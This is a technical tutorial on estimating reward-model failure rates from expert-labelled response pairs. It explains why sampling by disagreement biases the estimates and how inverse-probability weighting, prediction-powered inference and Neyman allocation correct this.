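Sampling for disagreement can also mislead when the aim is to rank several reward models. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models on the cases where the models differed most. They took 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks, rewrote them to be harder and more varied, and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models. This gives 10,000 possible response pairs, the same number as in our worked example.

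Each reward model scored the responses, and the researchers rescaled its scores to run from 0 to 1. Let m₁ be the first reward model's score for response A minus its score for response B, and m₂ the same margin for the second model. Then

discrepancy = |m₁ − m₂|

For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, Luo and colleagues kept the ten response pairs with the largest discrepancy, or 450 in total. Claude Sonnet 4, the "oracle", picked the better response in each pair. The researchers then calculated how often each reward model agreed with the oracle on the response pairs from pairings that included that model. The table shows these agreement rates beside the RewardBench 2 scores that Malik and colleagues list for seven of the same models.

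| Reward model | Agreement with oracle | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| Reward-Model-Mistral-7B | 65.3% | – |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 48.3% | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% | 78.4 |
| Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large | 36.7% | – |
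| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% | 84.1 |

The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, which has almost nothing to do with how good the models are. When two models prefer opposite responses and the oracle has to pick one, exactly one model agrees with it. Each such case adds one success and one error to the totals, so the average across these cases is 50%. The overall average could differ a little from 50% because the selection rule doesn't strictly require opposite preferences. Two models that both prefer A, one slightly and one strongly, can also have a large discrepancy.

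A very accurate model can therefore score badly. Suppose one reward model fails on 1% of the pairs in a pool and another fails on 3%, with no overlap. They conflict on 4% of the pairs, and the second model is wrong in three quarters of those conflicts, so its agreement rate is 25%. That is about the same as the lowest figure in the table, although the model is right on 97% of the pool.

Luo and colleagues point out that Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last in their competition but leads RewardBench 2, and they infer that static benchmarks may overestimate its robustness. The 24.9% alone can't support this, because it isn't on the same scale as a benchmark score. The ranking is better evidence, since the model lost most of its largest disagreements with the others. The two rankings have a slightly negative correlation (−0.32) across the seven models in both lists, though seven models are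 too few for a firm conclusion.

The ranking was also similar across five runs with different prompts and language models, and changed little when the researchers used the top 5 or the top 100 cases per pairing. On 200 of the cases, the majority verdict of three language-processing researchers matched the oracle 94.5% of the time. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to chance or a quirk of one judge. But a biased selection rule also gives stable results, so we can't infer from the ranking's stability that it reflects accuracy on ordinary pairs.

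There are reasons to doubt that it does. Each model's scores are rescaled by its highest and lowest, so one extreme score can shrink all of that model's other margins. The other model's margins then determine which cases look most contested. The published examples are also largely matters of taste. In one, two responses correctly explain that lemmings don't commit mass suicide. The oracle favoured the more detailed response and the Skywork V2 model scored the shorter one higher, which the researchers count as a bias towards brevity. A reader who wanted a quick answer might prefer the shorter one too.

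On RM-Bench, another benchmark, which tests for subtle errors and stylistic bias, the model that came last in the competition scored higher than a later version of the winner. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists average scores of 92.8 and 67.6, and scores of 86.5 and 42.1 on the hardest part. RM-Bench is also a static benchmark, so the Skywork V2 model may still be unusually well suited to such tests. But these results make it plausible that the competition partly rewarded a preference for detail and formatting.

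A more direct test of robustness would change the same pairs and measure the effect on each model. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes changes such as adding typos to the prompt or altering the response style, then tests whether the model's confidence in the better response falls by more than chance would explain. Each model is compared with itself, so the result doesn't depend on which other models are included.

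The 450 pairs can still be useful for finding errors. Luo and colleagues also trained a reward model on 4,500 pairs chosen by the same method. Its overall score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, although it got worse at spotting off-topic answers and slightly worse on safety.

### Comparing two reward models by their conflicts

There is a valid way to compare two reward models using only the pairs on which they disagree. If both prefer the same response, they are either both right or both wrong, so the pair adds the same amount to each failure rate and cancels from the difference. What remains is

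old rate − new rate = c × (share for new − share for old)

where c is the share of the pool on which the models conflict, and the two shares are how often experts side with each model in those conflicts. If an expert calls a pair a tie, neither model has failed and the pair adds nothing.

Suppose an old and a new reward model conflict on 8% of the 10,000 pairs. The auditor draws 100 of those 800 conflicts at random, and experts side with the new model on 65 and the old one on 35. The new model's failure rate is then lower by an estimated 0.08 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points. If the auditor sampled at random from the whole pool instead, they would have to label about 1,250 pairs to get 100 conflicts. Luo and colleagues found that random response pairs gave unstable rankings, but they could have addressed this by sampling conflicts at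 random instead of choosing the most extreme ones.

The random draw matters because the largest conflicts may not be typical of the rest. Suppose experts would agree with the new model on 520 of all 800 conflicts, but on only 20 of the 100 with the largest discrepancy, perhaps because the new model gives long answers scores that are far too low. An auditor who labelled only those 100 would calculate 0.08 × (0.20 − 0.80) and conclude that the new model fails 4.8 percentage points more often, when it actually fails 2.4 points less often. Those 100 conflicts are useful for discovering the problem with long answers, but not for choosing between the models.

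Even a random sample of conflicts gives only the difference between the two models' failure rates. In this example, the models could fail on 2.8% and 5.2% of the pool, or on 30% and 32.4%, depending on how many failures they share. To calculate the absolute rates, the auditor needs one of them from another source. If an earlier audit had reliably measured the old model's rate at 5.4%, the new model's rate would be about 3.0%.

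In *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023) used this approach to test an update to software that screens alerts from implanted heart monitors. The old and new versions disagreed on 307 of 4,302 recordings, and experts labelled only those. An earlier study had found that the old version correctly dismissed 72.7% of false alarms. Starting from that figure, the researchers estimated 87.5% for the new version. They then had experts label every recording in a separate set of 1,372, where the new version correctly dismissed 88.9% of false alarms.

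The match is less reassuring than it looks, because the old version dismissed 81.4% of false alarms in the second set, not the assumed 72.7%. If the researchers had started from 81.4%, the same 307 labels would have given an estimate of about 96%. The new rate is the old rate plus an amount determined by the conflicts, so it includes any error in the old rate.

The cancellation also works only when every pair counts equally. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) reports 108 comparisons between classifiers on nine datasets. In every comparison, labels on the disagreements were enough to determine which classifier was more accurate. But they were never enough to determine which did better under a measure that penalises confident errors more heavily, because two classifiers can make the same error with different confidence. An auditor who gives more weight to a reward model's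 confident failures would have the same problem.

The shared cases also matter for F1, which combines the fraction of a classifier's positive predictions that are right with the fraction of actual positives it finds. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings*, give an example with ten items, four of them positive. Two classifiers disagree on three items, and we know the right answers for those three. The F1 scores could be 0.20 and 0, or 0.80 and 0.86, depending on which of the other seven items are positive, so either classifier could have the higher score.

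The same goes for comparing models by their worst subject, a problem that *Agnostic Multi-Group Active Learning* (2023) analyses. Suppose the new reward model fails two percentage points less often than the old one in law and two points more often in medicine. If most shared failures are in law, law is the worst subject for both models, and the new model does better there. If most are in medicine, that is the worst subject for both, and the old model does better. The auditor can't tell which case holds without labelling some pairs on which the models agree.

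### When the naive rate is too low

The naive rate understates the true failure rate when failures are less likely to be selected than other pairs. In the worked example, an auditor who labels only pairs on which all signals agree gets a naive rate of 2%, less than half the true rate. Removing ambiguous cases to get cleaner labels has a similar effect, even if unintended.

One of the classifiers in *Automatically Classifying Kano Model Factors in App Reviews* (2023), based on the language model RoBERTa, was right on 77.5% of reviews where the human annotators had initially agreed and 43.7% where they hadn't. Dropping the disputed reviews would have made the classifier look much more accurate than it was.

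Benchmarks for reward models may have the same problem. For the factuality questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had two language models judge whether each response was accurate, and kept only the responses on which both agreed. This filtering probably makes the labels more reliable, but if reward models fail more often on the responses that were hard to judge, it also makes their failure rate look lower.

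If an auditor searches for conflicts and then drops every pair on which the experts disagree, the search raises the naive rate and dropping pairs may lower it. There's no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

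## Correcting the rate by weighting each label by its chance of selection

The sample of 100, 100 and 200 pairs from the three groups gave a naive rate of 23.5% instead of 5.4%. The auditor can correct this because they chose how heavily to sample each group.

Before drawing the sample, the auditor gives every pair in the pool a selection probability above zero and saves it with the pair's identifier. A random number generator picks the pairs, experts label all of them, and the auditor weights each label by the inverse of its pair's selection probability. Saving the probabilities of all 10,000 pairs lets the auditor check their sum, which should equal the number of labels the auditor plans to buy. In this sample, the probabilities are 1.25%, 6.67% and 40% in the three groups, and 8,000 × 1.25% + 1,500 × 6.67% + 500 × 40% comes to 400.

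The auditor should keep the pairs as drawn, because swapping a dull pair for a more interesting one changes both pairs' chances of selection by an unknown amount. An auditor who wants fewer pairs from an overrepresented topic can lower those pairs' chances before the draw.

### The Horvitz–Thompson estimator

As before, π is a pair's selection probability, and y is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. With N pairs in the pool, the formula that Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952 is

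weighted estimate = (1/N) × Σ y/π, summed over the labelled pairs

A labeled pair's weight, 1/π, is the number of pairs in the pool that it represents. With 100 labels for 8,000 pairs, each labeled pair represents 80.

| Group | Labelled | Selection probability | Weight | Failures found | Weighted failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All signals agree | 100 | 1.25% | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| Some conflict | 100 | 6.67% | 15 | 12 | 180 |
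| Strong conflict | 200 | 40% | 2.5 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 400 | | | 94 | 540 |

Dividing 540 by 10,000 gives 5.4%, the true rate.

To see why this works, let s be 1 if a pair is in the sample and 0 if it isn't. The sum over the labelled pairs then equals the sum of s × y/π over the whole pool. Over many repeated draws, s averages π by the definition of π, so s × y/π averages y. Adding up y over the pool gives the number of failures, and dividing by N gives the true failure rate.

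The proof makes no assumption about the signals, so the weighted estimate would be unbiased even if disagreement had nothing to do with failure. The proof also holds when one pair's selection affects another's, as happens when the auditor draws exactly 100 pairs from a group.

The table matches the true rate exactly because it uses the expected number of failures. A real draw might find three failures among the unanimous pairs instead of two, which would raise the estimate to 6.2%. "Unbiased" only means that these sampling errors average out over all possible samples. Weighting also does not correct wrong expert labels, and a mistake on a pair with a weight of 80 counts 80 times.

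The same weights work for anything the experts record about a pair. Suppose two experts review each pair, and they disagree on 10 of the unanimous pairs, 20 of those with some conflict and 80 of those in strong conflict. They disagree on 110 of the 400 pairs, or 27.5%, but the weighted total is an estimated 800 + 300 + 200 = 1,300 pairs, or 13% of the pool.

Weighting can also change which problem looks most urgent. Suppose a bias towards long answers explains 40 of the 80 failures with strong conflict, 2 of the 12 with some conflict and neither of the 2 where all signals agree. The bias accounts for 42 of the 94 failures found, or 45%. After weighting, it accounts for 40 × 2.5 + 2 × 15 = 130 of the estimated 540 failures in the pool, or 24%. A developer who wants to lower the failure rate should use the weighted share.

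### Dividing by the weights instead of the pool size

The auditor in the worked example decided in advance how many pairs to draw from each group. The auditor could instead flip a separate weighted coin for every pair to decide whether to label it. The selection probabilities can be the same, but the number of labels then varies. With the probabilities in the table, the number of labels would average 400 and typically differ from that by about 18.

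This causes a problem for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Suppose the coin flips select 110 unanimous pairs instead of 100, and the experts again find 2, 12 and 80 failures. The estimated failure rate is still 5.4%. But the sample also contains 108, 88 and 120 pairs on which the reward model did not fail. Their weights add up to 10,260, so the same formula estimates the share of pairs without a failure at 102.6%. The two estimated shares add up to 108% instead of 100% because the labelled pairs' weights add up to 10,800 rather than 10,000.

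The Hájek estimator fixes this by dividing by the sum of the weights:

Hájek estimate = Σ y/π ÷ Σ 1/π, both summed over the labelled pairs

The Hájek estimator gives 540/10,800, or 5.0%, for failures and 95.0% for the rest. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) describes it as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator divided by an estimate of the number one. In this example, that estimate is 1.08. The division usually makes the result less variable.

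The Hájek estimator has a small bias. *Worth Weighting?* (2017) notes that this bias shrinks in proportion to the expected number of labels and vanishes when every unit has the same selection probability. Hájek can be much more accurate than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. When *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026) compared the two on financial data, the Horvitz–Thompson estimates were off by about twice as much on average. However, the Horvitz–Thompson confidence intervals were more reliable. In the Hong Kong data, with 5% of the records sampled, they contained the true value 91.5% of the time, compared with 84.9% for Hájek. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) says the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is rarely a good choice in practice because it is unstable in small samples.

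That advice matters less for a reward model that seldom fails. If pairs are selected for labelling by coin flip in the worked example, both estimators would typically miss the failure rate by about 1.2 or 1.3 percentage points. The Horvitz–Thompson error is this small because most labelled pairs aren't failures and add nothing to the sum, however many are selected. If we instead estimated the share of pairs without a failure, Horvitz–Thompson would typically miss by 8 points and Hájek still by 1.3.

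Hájek is therefore the safer choice when the number of labels varies and the auditor is estimating something common. It is also the only one of the two that works when nobody knows the pool's size, as with a sample from live traffic. When the auditor draws a fixed number from each group, the weights sum to exactly 10,000 and the two estimates are identical.

Some auditors will want to give every pair a different probability of selection, such as one that rises smoothly with the size of the disagreement, while keeping to a budget of 400 pairs. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) recommends conditional Poisson sampling. In its simplest form, the auditor repeats the whole round of coin flips until a round selects exactly 400 pairs.

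Repeating the flips changes the selection probabilities, so the coins need adjusting first. For example, an auditor who can label only one of two pairs might want to select the first with probability 90% and the second with probability 10%. Coins with those same probabilities select only the first pair 81% of the time and only the second 1% of the time, so the first pair is selected in 81/82, or 98.8%, of the rounds that select exactly one pair. Coins with probabilities of 75% and 25% give the intended 90% and 10%. Software can find the right coin probabilities for a large pool. Skalnes and Oberst prove that in large samples the fixed-size draw is never less precise than independent flips.

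### Pairs that can enter by more than one route

An auditor may keep several lists, such as one of pairs on which the judges split and another of pairs on which the reward model contradicts the lay label, and sample each separately. A pair on several lists has several chances of selection. If the draws are independent, the pair stays out of the sample only when every list misses it:

π = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − π_k)

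Suppose an auditor randomly samples 20% of one list, 10% of another, and 1% of the whole pool. The chance that all three samples miss a pair on both lists is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99, or 71.3%, so the pair's selection probability is 28.7% and its weight is 1/0.287, or about 3.5.

A pair's weight depends on its chance of being picked by any of the draws, so the weight is the same whichever draw picked it. If the random draw picked a pair that another draw could also have picked, using only the random draw's 1% chance would wrongly count the pair 100 times. The auditor therefore has to check every labelled pair against all the lists, including those for draws that could have picked it but didn't. If two draws pick the same pair, an expert needs to label it only once, and the auditor enters it in the estimate only once.

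The rule also covers repeated draws from one list. Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* explains how YouTube estimates the share of its videos that violate its policies. The sampler makes n draws and can pick the same video more than once, so a video with chance q of being picked at each draw enters the sample with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a pair reaches an expert through two stages of selection, its selection probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage. Suppose two cheaper annotators label a random 10% of the pool, and an expert then reviews 25% of the pairs they labelled. Each pair's selection probability is 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5%, so its weight is 1/0.025 = 40.

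Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, simulated a process like this, with 50,000 items per run. In two of their three scenarios, the expert was eleven times as likely to review an item when the annotators disagreed about it. When the target was a simple rate, 95% intervals that took the annotators' majority label as the truth contained the true rate in only 43% to 82% of runs, depending on the scenario. Intervals based on the weighted expert labels contained it in about 94% of runs in every scenario.

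### Using predictions for the unlabelled pairs

The formulas so far ignore the 9,600 pairs that no expert has seen, although the auditor knows a good deal about them. Suppose a further judge, which played no part in sorting the pairs into groups, reads all 10,000 and gives each a failure score f, from 0 for "certainly not a failure" to 1 for "certainly a failure". The average score is already a rough estimate of the failure rate, and the expert labels can correct it:

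difference estimate = (1/N) × Σ f over the pool + (1/N) × Σ (y − f)/π over the labelled pairs

The second term is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the judge's average error. Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published the full formula in 1976 as the difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) shows that the two are the same formula for the average of a randomly labelled pool, and argues that machine-learning researchers have not fully acknowledged this.

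Suppose the judge gives only scores of 0 and 1, and flags 700 pairs as failures.

| Group | Flagged in pool | Flagged among labelled | Failures found | Weighted correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All signals agree | 240 | 3 | 2 | −80 |
| Some conflict | 240 | 16 | 12 | −60 |
| Strong conflict | 220 | 88 | 80 | −20 |
| Total | 700 | 107 | 94 | −160 |

The judge alone would put the failure rate at 7.0%. The correction of −160 brings the total down to 540, or 5.4%.

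The predictions help when the draw is unlucky. Suppose the sample of unanimous pairs includes a third failure in place of an unflagged pair that isn't a failure. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate then rises to 6.2%. If the judge flagged the third failure, its label and score are both 1, so it adds nothing to the correction and the difference estimate stays at 5.4%. If the judge missed it, the difference estimate also rises to 6.2%. Predictions therefore help more when they match the experts' labels more closely. When Chew and Williams used the cheaper annotators' labels as predictions, the typical error in the estimated rate fell by 19% in their easiest scenario and by 1% in their hardest.

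A bad judge makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, provided its predictions do not depend on the sample. *Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) states this condition. An auditor breaks it by training a failure predictor on the same expert labels that later correct it. The predictor then looks more accurate on the labelled pairs than it is elsewhere. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, call this double-dipping and found that it made confidence intervals too narrow on housing data. The usual remedy is to split the labelled pairs into several parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

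Another version of the estimator limits the error a useless judge can add by multiplying every score by a number λ, which the auditor estimates from the data. With λ = 1 it is the difference estimator, and with λ = 0 it is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Kawano and colleagues point out that λ moves towards zero when the scores have no predictive value.

None of this removes the need for the selection probabilities. Prediction-powered inference, in its basic form, assumes that the labelled items are a random sample, so it corrects the predictions by the plain average of y − f. In the worked example, the experts found 94 failures and the judge flagged 107 of the same 400 pairs, so the plain average is −13/400, or −3.25%. Applying that to the judge's 7.0% gives 3.75%, well below the true rate. The bias is

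bias = Cov(π, y − f) / mean(π)

which is the formula for the naive rate's bias with the judge's error in place of the failure itself. This judge flags too many pairs everywhere, but the excess is 4 points in the contested groups and 1 point among the unanimous pairs. The sample contains mostly contested pairs, so the plain average corrects too much. A different judge could push the estimate the other way. As with the naive rate, more labels would not help.

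The correction also fails if the judge changes during scoring. Mozer notes that companies often update language models without notice, so one version may score the labelled items and another the rest. The auditor then can't use the errors on the labelled items to estimate the errors on the rest. An auditor can avoid this by scoring the whole pool in one run with a fixed version of the judge.

A single correction for the whole pool can bias comparisons between subjects. If the judge overstates the failure rate by three points in law and one point in medicine, the corrected rates still overstate law's failure rate relative to medicine's by two points. Mozer shows that this error doesn't shrink as the number of labels grows. Calculating a separate correction for each subject removes it.

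### Pairs with no chance of selection

Every formula in this section divides by π, the probability that a pair is selected, so none of them can account for a pair whose probability is zero. In *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) present a method for correcting machine-made labels that requires each document's probability of being selected for expert labeling to be known and above zero. Drawing 100 documents at random from 10,000 meets this requirement because each has a 1% chance of selection, but ranking the documents and taking the top 100 does not, because the rest have no chance of selection.

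Suppose an auditor ranks the pool of 10,000 pairs by disagreement and has experts label all 500 pairs in strong conflict. Those pairs had a selection probability of 1, and the other 9,500 had a probability of 0. The experts find 200 failures. If none of the unlabeled pairs is a failure, the failure rate is 200/10,000, or 2%. If all of them are failures, it is 9,700/10,000, or 97%. The labels are consistent with any rate between 2% and 97%.

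The problem is easy to miss because the formulas still produce numbers. The Horvitz–Thompson formula gives 2%, as if no unlabelled pair were a failure. The Hájek formula gives 40%, as if the unlabelled pairs failed as often as the labelled ones. The auditor could narrow the range by assuming that the other pairs fail no more often than those in strong conflict. This assumption is plausible, but it only lowers the upper limit to 40%, and the auditor can't confirm it from the 500 labels.

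The judges who formed the groups can't fill the gap either, because they miss the 160 failures on which every signal agrees.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) shows with real data that checking only flagged items can miss large errors. A language model had labelled 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the jobs that weren't remote, so anyone who checked only the flagged postings would have found its labels highly precise. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and those paid about 8% more than comparable ones it caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap between remote and other jobs was nearly 40% too small. Farahat recommends having people read a random sample of unflagged postings as well as flagged ones. The unflagged group is so large that each posting read from it can represent 300.

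A reward-model audit that has already searched the top of a ranking can recover in the same way. The auditor draws a random top-up sample from the pairs that no expert has labelled and calculates

estimate = (failures already found + unlabelled pairs × failure share in the top-up) / N

where the number of unlabelled pairs is the number before the top-up. Suppose the auditor can pay for 190 more labels. Each top-up pair stands for 9,500/190 = 50 pairs. If the experts find seven failures among them, the estimate is (200 + 7 × 50)/10,000, or 5.5%. The 500 pairs from the search keep a weight of 1, because they stand only for themselves.

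This works however the auditor chose the first 500 pairs. Once those pairs have labels, the auditor knows how many are failures and only has to estimate the number in the rest of the pool, which the top-up does without bias. The auditor has to draw the top-up from all the remaining pairs. If it came only from pairs with some conflict, the 8,000 unanimous pairs would still have no chance of selection.

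It's easier to avoid zero probabilities from the start. Chew and Williams advise giving cases on which the annotators agree a small, nonzero chance of expert review, because otherwise errors in items that seem easy would go undetected. In their simulations, guaranteeing such cases at least a 5% chance made little difference, because the review rule already gave them some chance.

A group's chance of selection can also become zero by accident. Liu warns that this can happen when sampling rates are based on past results. If earlier audits found no violations among low-scoring videos, the estimated violation rate for that group is zero, and the next audit may never sample it. One safeguard is to draw part of the sample at random from the whole pool and the rest by targeting. Liu gives 10% to 50% as the usual range for the random part. If 20% of the draws are random, no pair's weight can exceed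 five times its weight under purely random sampling.

### Probabilities that nobody recorded

Sometimes the auditor drew pairs at random but didn't save the selection probabilities. If the code and its inputs still exist, the auditor can estimate those probabilities by rerunning the draw several thousand times with different random seeds and counting how often each pair comes up. Chew and Williams accept probabilities reconstructed from the design record, but they warn that their method can't repair a review process that followed undocumented rules. The other weighting formulas have the same limit.

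The top-up sample is the better choice when the record is missing. The auditor gives each labelled pair a weight of 1, as if it had been certain to enter the sample, and draws at random from the rest. This loses precision, because a random label that could have represented 80 pairs now represents only one, but the auditor doesn't have to guess how anyone chose the earlier pairs.

Boeschoten, Scholtus and van Delden (2021), in *A note on efficient audit sample selection*, propose another way to reuse a selective audit. Their method adds new cases, and if necessary drops old ones, until the sample is representative with respect to chosen background characteristics. In a reward-model audit, these might be prompt subject and response length. The method can save labels, but unlike a random top-up, it assumes that the recorded information captures everything that links selection to the true answer.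 If someone picked pairs because the reward model's choice looked wrong, matching on subject and length won't remove that bias.

### Missing verdicts

Even a carefully logged sample can give a wrong rate if some verdicts are missing. Liu describes a common case at YouTube, where reviewers start with the highest-scoring videos to remove bad content quickly. When the analyst calculates the rate, most of the missing verdicts are therefore for low-scoring videos.

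Suppose the experts in our audit likewise start with the most contested pairs. By the deadline they have labelled all the sampled pairs except 50 of the 100 unanimous ones, and they have found one failure among the unanimous pairs they labelled. The Horvitz–Thompson total is 80 + 180 + 200 = 460, which gives an estimate of 4.6%. This is too low because the missing pairs count as non-failures. The weights of the labelled pairs add up to only 6,000, so the Hájek estimate is 460/6,000, or 7.7%. This is too high because the unanimous pairs are underrepresented.

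The auditor can correct this by post-stratification, which uses the known size of each group, or stratum:

post-stratified estimate = Σ (pairs in stratum / N) × (failures found in stratum / verdicts received in stratum)

One failure in 50 verdicts is 2%, the same as two in 100, so the unanimous pairs contribute 160 failures and the estimate returns to 5.4%. In effect, each of the 50 finished pairs has a weight of 160 instead of 80. The post-stratified and Horvitz–Thompson estimates are the same when the auditor has drawn a fixed number of pairs from each stratum and every verdict arrives.

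Post-stratification assumes that, within a stratum, pairs without a verdict are as likely to be failures as pairs with one. This is reasonable if the experts ran out of time while working through the stratum in random order, but doubtful if they skipped pairs they found hard. Liu notes that videos that break the rules may take longer to verify, so leaving out unfinished reviews can make violations look rarer than they are. No weighting can correct for this, and Liu recommends waiting until few verdicts are missing.

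If some verdicts never arrive, the auditor can calculate the estimate twice, counting every pair without a verdict first as a failure and then as a non-failure. Five missing verdicts among the strong conflicts represent 12.5 pairs, so the two estimates differ by about 0.1 percentage points. Five among the unanimous pairs represent 400 pairs, so the estimates differ by 4 points. An auditor with time for only a few reminders should therefore send them about the unanimous pairs, even though the experts are less likely to find a failure there.

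## Dividing a small expert budget between finding and estimating

With weighting, one set of labels can be used both to find failures and to estimate their rate, but the two aims need labels in different places. Each label used on a strong conflict is one fewer for the 8,000 pairs on which all signals agree. The auditor's split of the 400 labels therefore determines how many failures turn up and how precise the rate estimate is.

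### Rare errors and release decisions

The main argument for finding failures is that training reinforces whatever the reward model scores too high, so an error that is rare in the pool can become common in the policy's outputs. Suppose one draft in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model always ranks first. A system that keeps the best of 64 drafts then returns a flawed answer 6.2% of the time (1 − 0.999⁶⁴). With 1,000 drafts, it does so 63% of the time.

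About 20 of 10,000 ordinary pairs would contain this flaw, so it adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate. A random sample of 400 of those pairs has a 44% chance of missing all 20. Missing them matters little to an auditor who cares only about the rate, but a developer about to train against the reward model would want to see an example.

The auditor could instead draw a new pool from optimised outputs. If each pair compares an answer from the best-of-64 system with an ordinary draft, about 6% of the pairs contain the flaw, which is common enough for 400 random labels to find about 25 of them. The measured rate also describes answers that users would see.

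This reply answers much of the argument, but optimised outputs exist only after someone has run the optimisation, and repairing a reward model takes less work before then. A policy trained for longer may also exploit an error that the current one never reached. On the other hand, the example assumes that optimisation always exploits the flaw, and Gui and colleagues found that such failures are rare.

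Developers need a failure rate to make decisions about release. A developer who will accept a rate of up to 8% can't apply that limit to a list of 160 failures. Developers also can't track progress by counting failures, because a drop from 90 in one audit to 60 in the next may mean that the reward model improved or that the judges got worse at flagging its errors.

### The precision of each split

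Suppose stratum h contains a share W_h of the pool and has a failure rate p_h, and the auditor labels n_h pairs from it at random. The variance of the weighted estimate is then

variance = Σ W_h² × p_h × (1 − p_h) / n_h

The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. The full formula multiplies each stratum's term by the share of the stratum that the auditor did not label, which would lower the standard errors here by only about 0.02 points.

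For the sample of 100, 100 and 200 pairs, the three terms are 0.000125, 0.000024 and 0.000003, so over 80% of the variance comes from the pairs on which all signals agree. These pairs rarely fail, but each labelled one represents 80 others.

Neyman worked out in 1934 how to minimise this variance for a fixed number of labels:

n_h proportional to W_h × √(p_h × (1 − p_h))

A stratum gets more labels if it is large or its failure rate is close to 50%, where a single label is hardest to predict. In the worked example, the three products are 0.112, 0.049 and 0.024, so Neyman allocation gives the strata 242, 105 and 53 labels.

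| Design for 400 labels | All agree / some conflict / strong conflict | Expected failures found | Standard error in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random | about 320 / 60 / 20 | 22 | 1.13 |
| Neyman | 242 / 105 / 53 | 39 | 0.93 |
| Compromise | 160 / 80 / 160 | 77 | 1.06 |
| Mixed | 100 / 100 / 200 | 94 | 1.23 |
| Half random, half strong conflict, rate from the random half | about 160 / 30 / 210 | 91 | 1.60 |
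| Only strong conflict | 0 / 0 / 400 | 160 | no valid rate |

The best design for estimating puts 60% of the labels, or 242 pairs, where everything agrees. Moving those labels to more interesting pairs would reduce precision where it matters for the estimate. The experts will find about five failures in the 242 pairs, so the work will feel wasteful to them.

In this example, random sampling is a poor choice for both finding failures and estimating their rate. Neyman allocation finds more failures and estimates the rate more precisely, with 400 labels giving about the same precision as 600 random ones. The compromise design finds 3.5 times as many failures as random sampling and has a slightly smaller standard error.

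Splitting the budget into a random half and a targeted half is popular because it's easy to explain. The auditor calculates the rate from the random half alone, so it needs no weights and the targeted search can't distort it. But this leaves half the labels out of the estimate. Post-stratifying all 400 labels would cut the standard error from 1.60 points to about 1.3.

An auditor can also work out a compromise from how much a failure is worth. When labels cost more in some strata than in others, survey statisticians divide Neyman's products by the square root of the cost. The same formula works here if each failure found refunds part of the cost of labelling:

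n_h proportional to W_h × √(p_h × (1 − p_h)) / √(1 − v × p_h)

Here v is the number of labels the auditor would give up to find one more failure. With v = 0 the formula gives Neyman allocation. With v = 2 the strata get 203, 99 and 98 labels, and the auditor finds about 55 failures and estimates the failure rate with a standard error of 0.96 points. With v = 2.4 the strata get 156, 78 and 166 labels, which is close to the compromise in the table. The formula stops working above v = 2.5, because the failures found per label in strong conflict would then be worth more than the label itself.

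These calculations use failure rates that the auditor doesn't know yet, but rough guesses are usually good enough. An auditor who guesses 5%, 15% and 30% instead of 2%, 12% and 40% would label 278, 85 and 37 pairs, and the standard error would be 0.94 points instead of 0.93. Guessing too low for the largest stratum, the unanimous pairs, does more harm. A guess of 0.2% there, with the other two guesses correct, assigns only 131 labels to that stratum and raises the standard error to 1.08 points. A wrong guess reduces precision but doesn't bias the weighted estimate.

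### The square-root rule

Stratified sampling treats all pairs in a group alike. An auditor with a finer score can instead give every pair its own selection probability. Let g be the estimated chance that a pair is a failure. If a weighted coin flip decides whether each pair gets a label, the expected variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

variance = (1/N²) × Σ g × (1/π − 1), summed over the pool

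For a fixed expected number of labels, this is smallest when π is proportional to √g. Liu derives the same rule for YouTube's audits of rule-breaking videos. In the worked example, a pair whose signals strongly conflict is 20 times as likely to be a failure as a pair on which all signals agree, but it should be only √20 (about 4.5) times as likely to go to an expert.

With post-stratification, the best probability of sampling a pair is proportional to √(g × (1 − g)), which is Neyman's rule for single pairs. It peaks at g = 50% and then falls, because an expert's verdict on a near-certain failure adds little to the estimate. Such a pair is still worth checking when the goal is to find failures. The two rules hardly differ when most values of g are small. At YouTube, sampling by a classifier's score and then post-stratifying more than tripled the number of violating videos in the sample and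 narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%.

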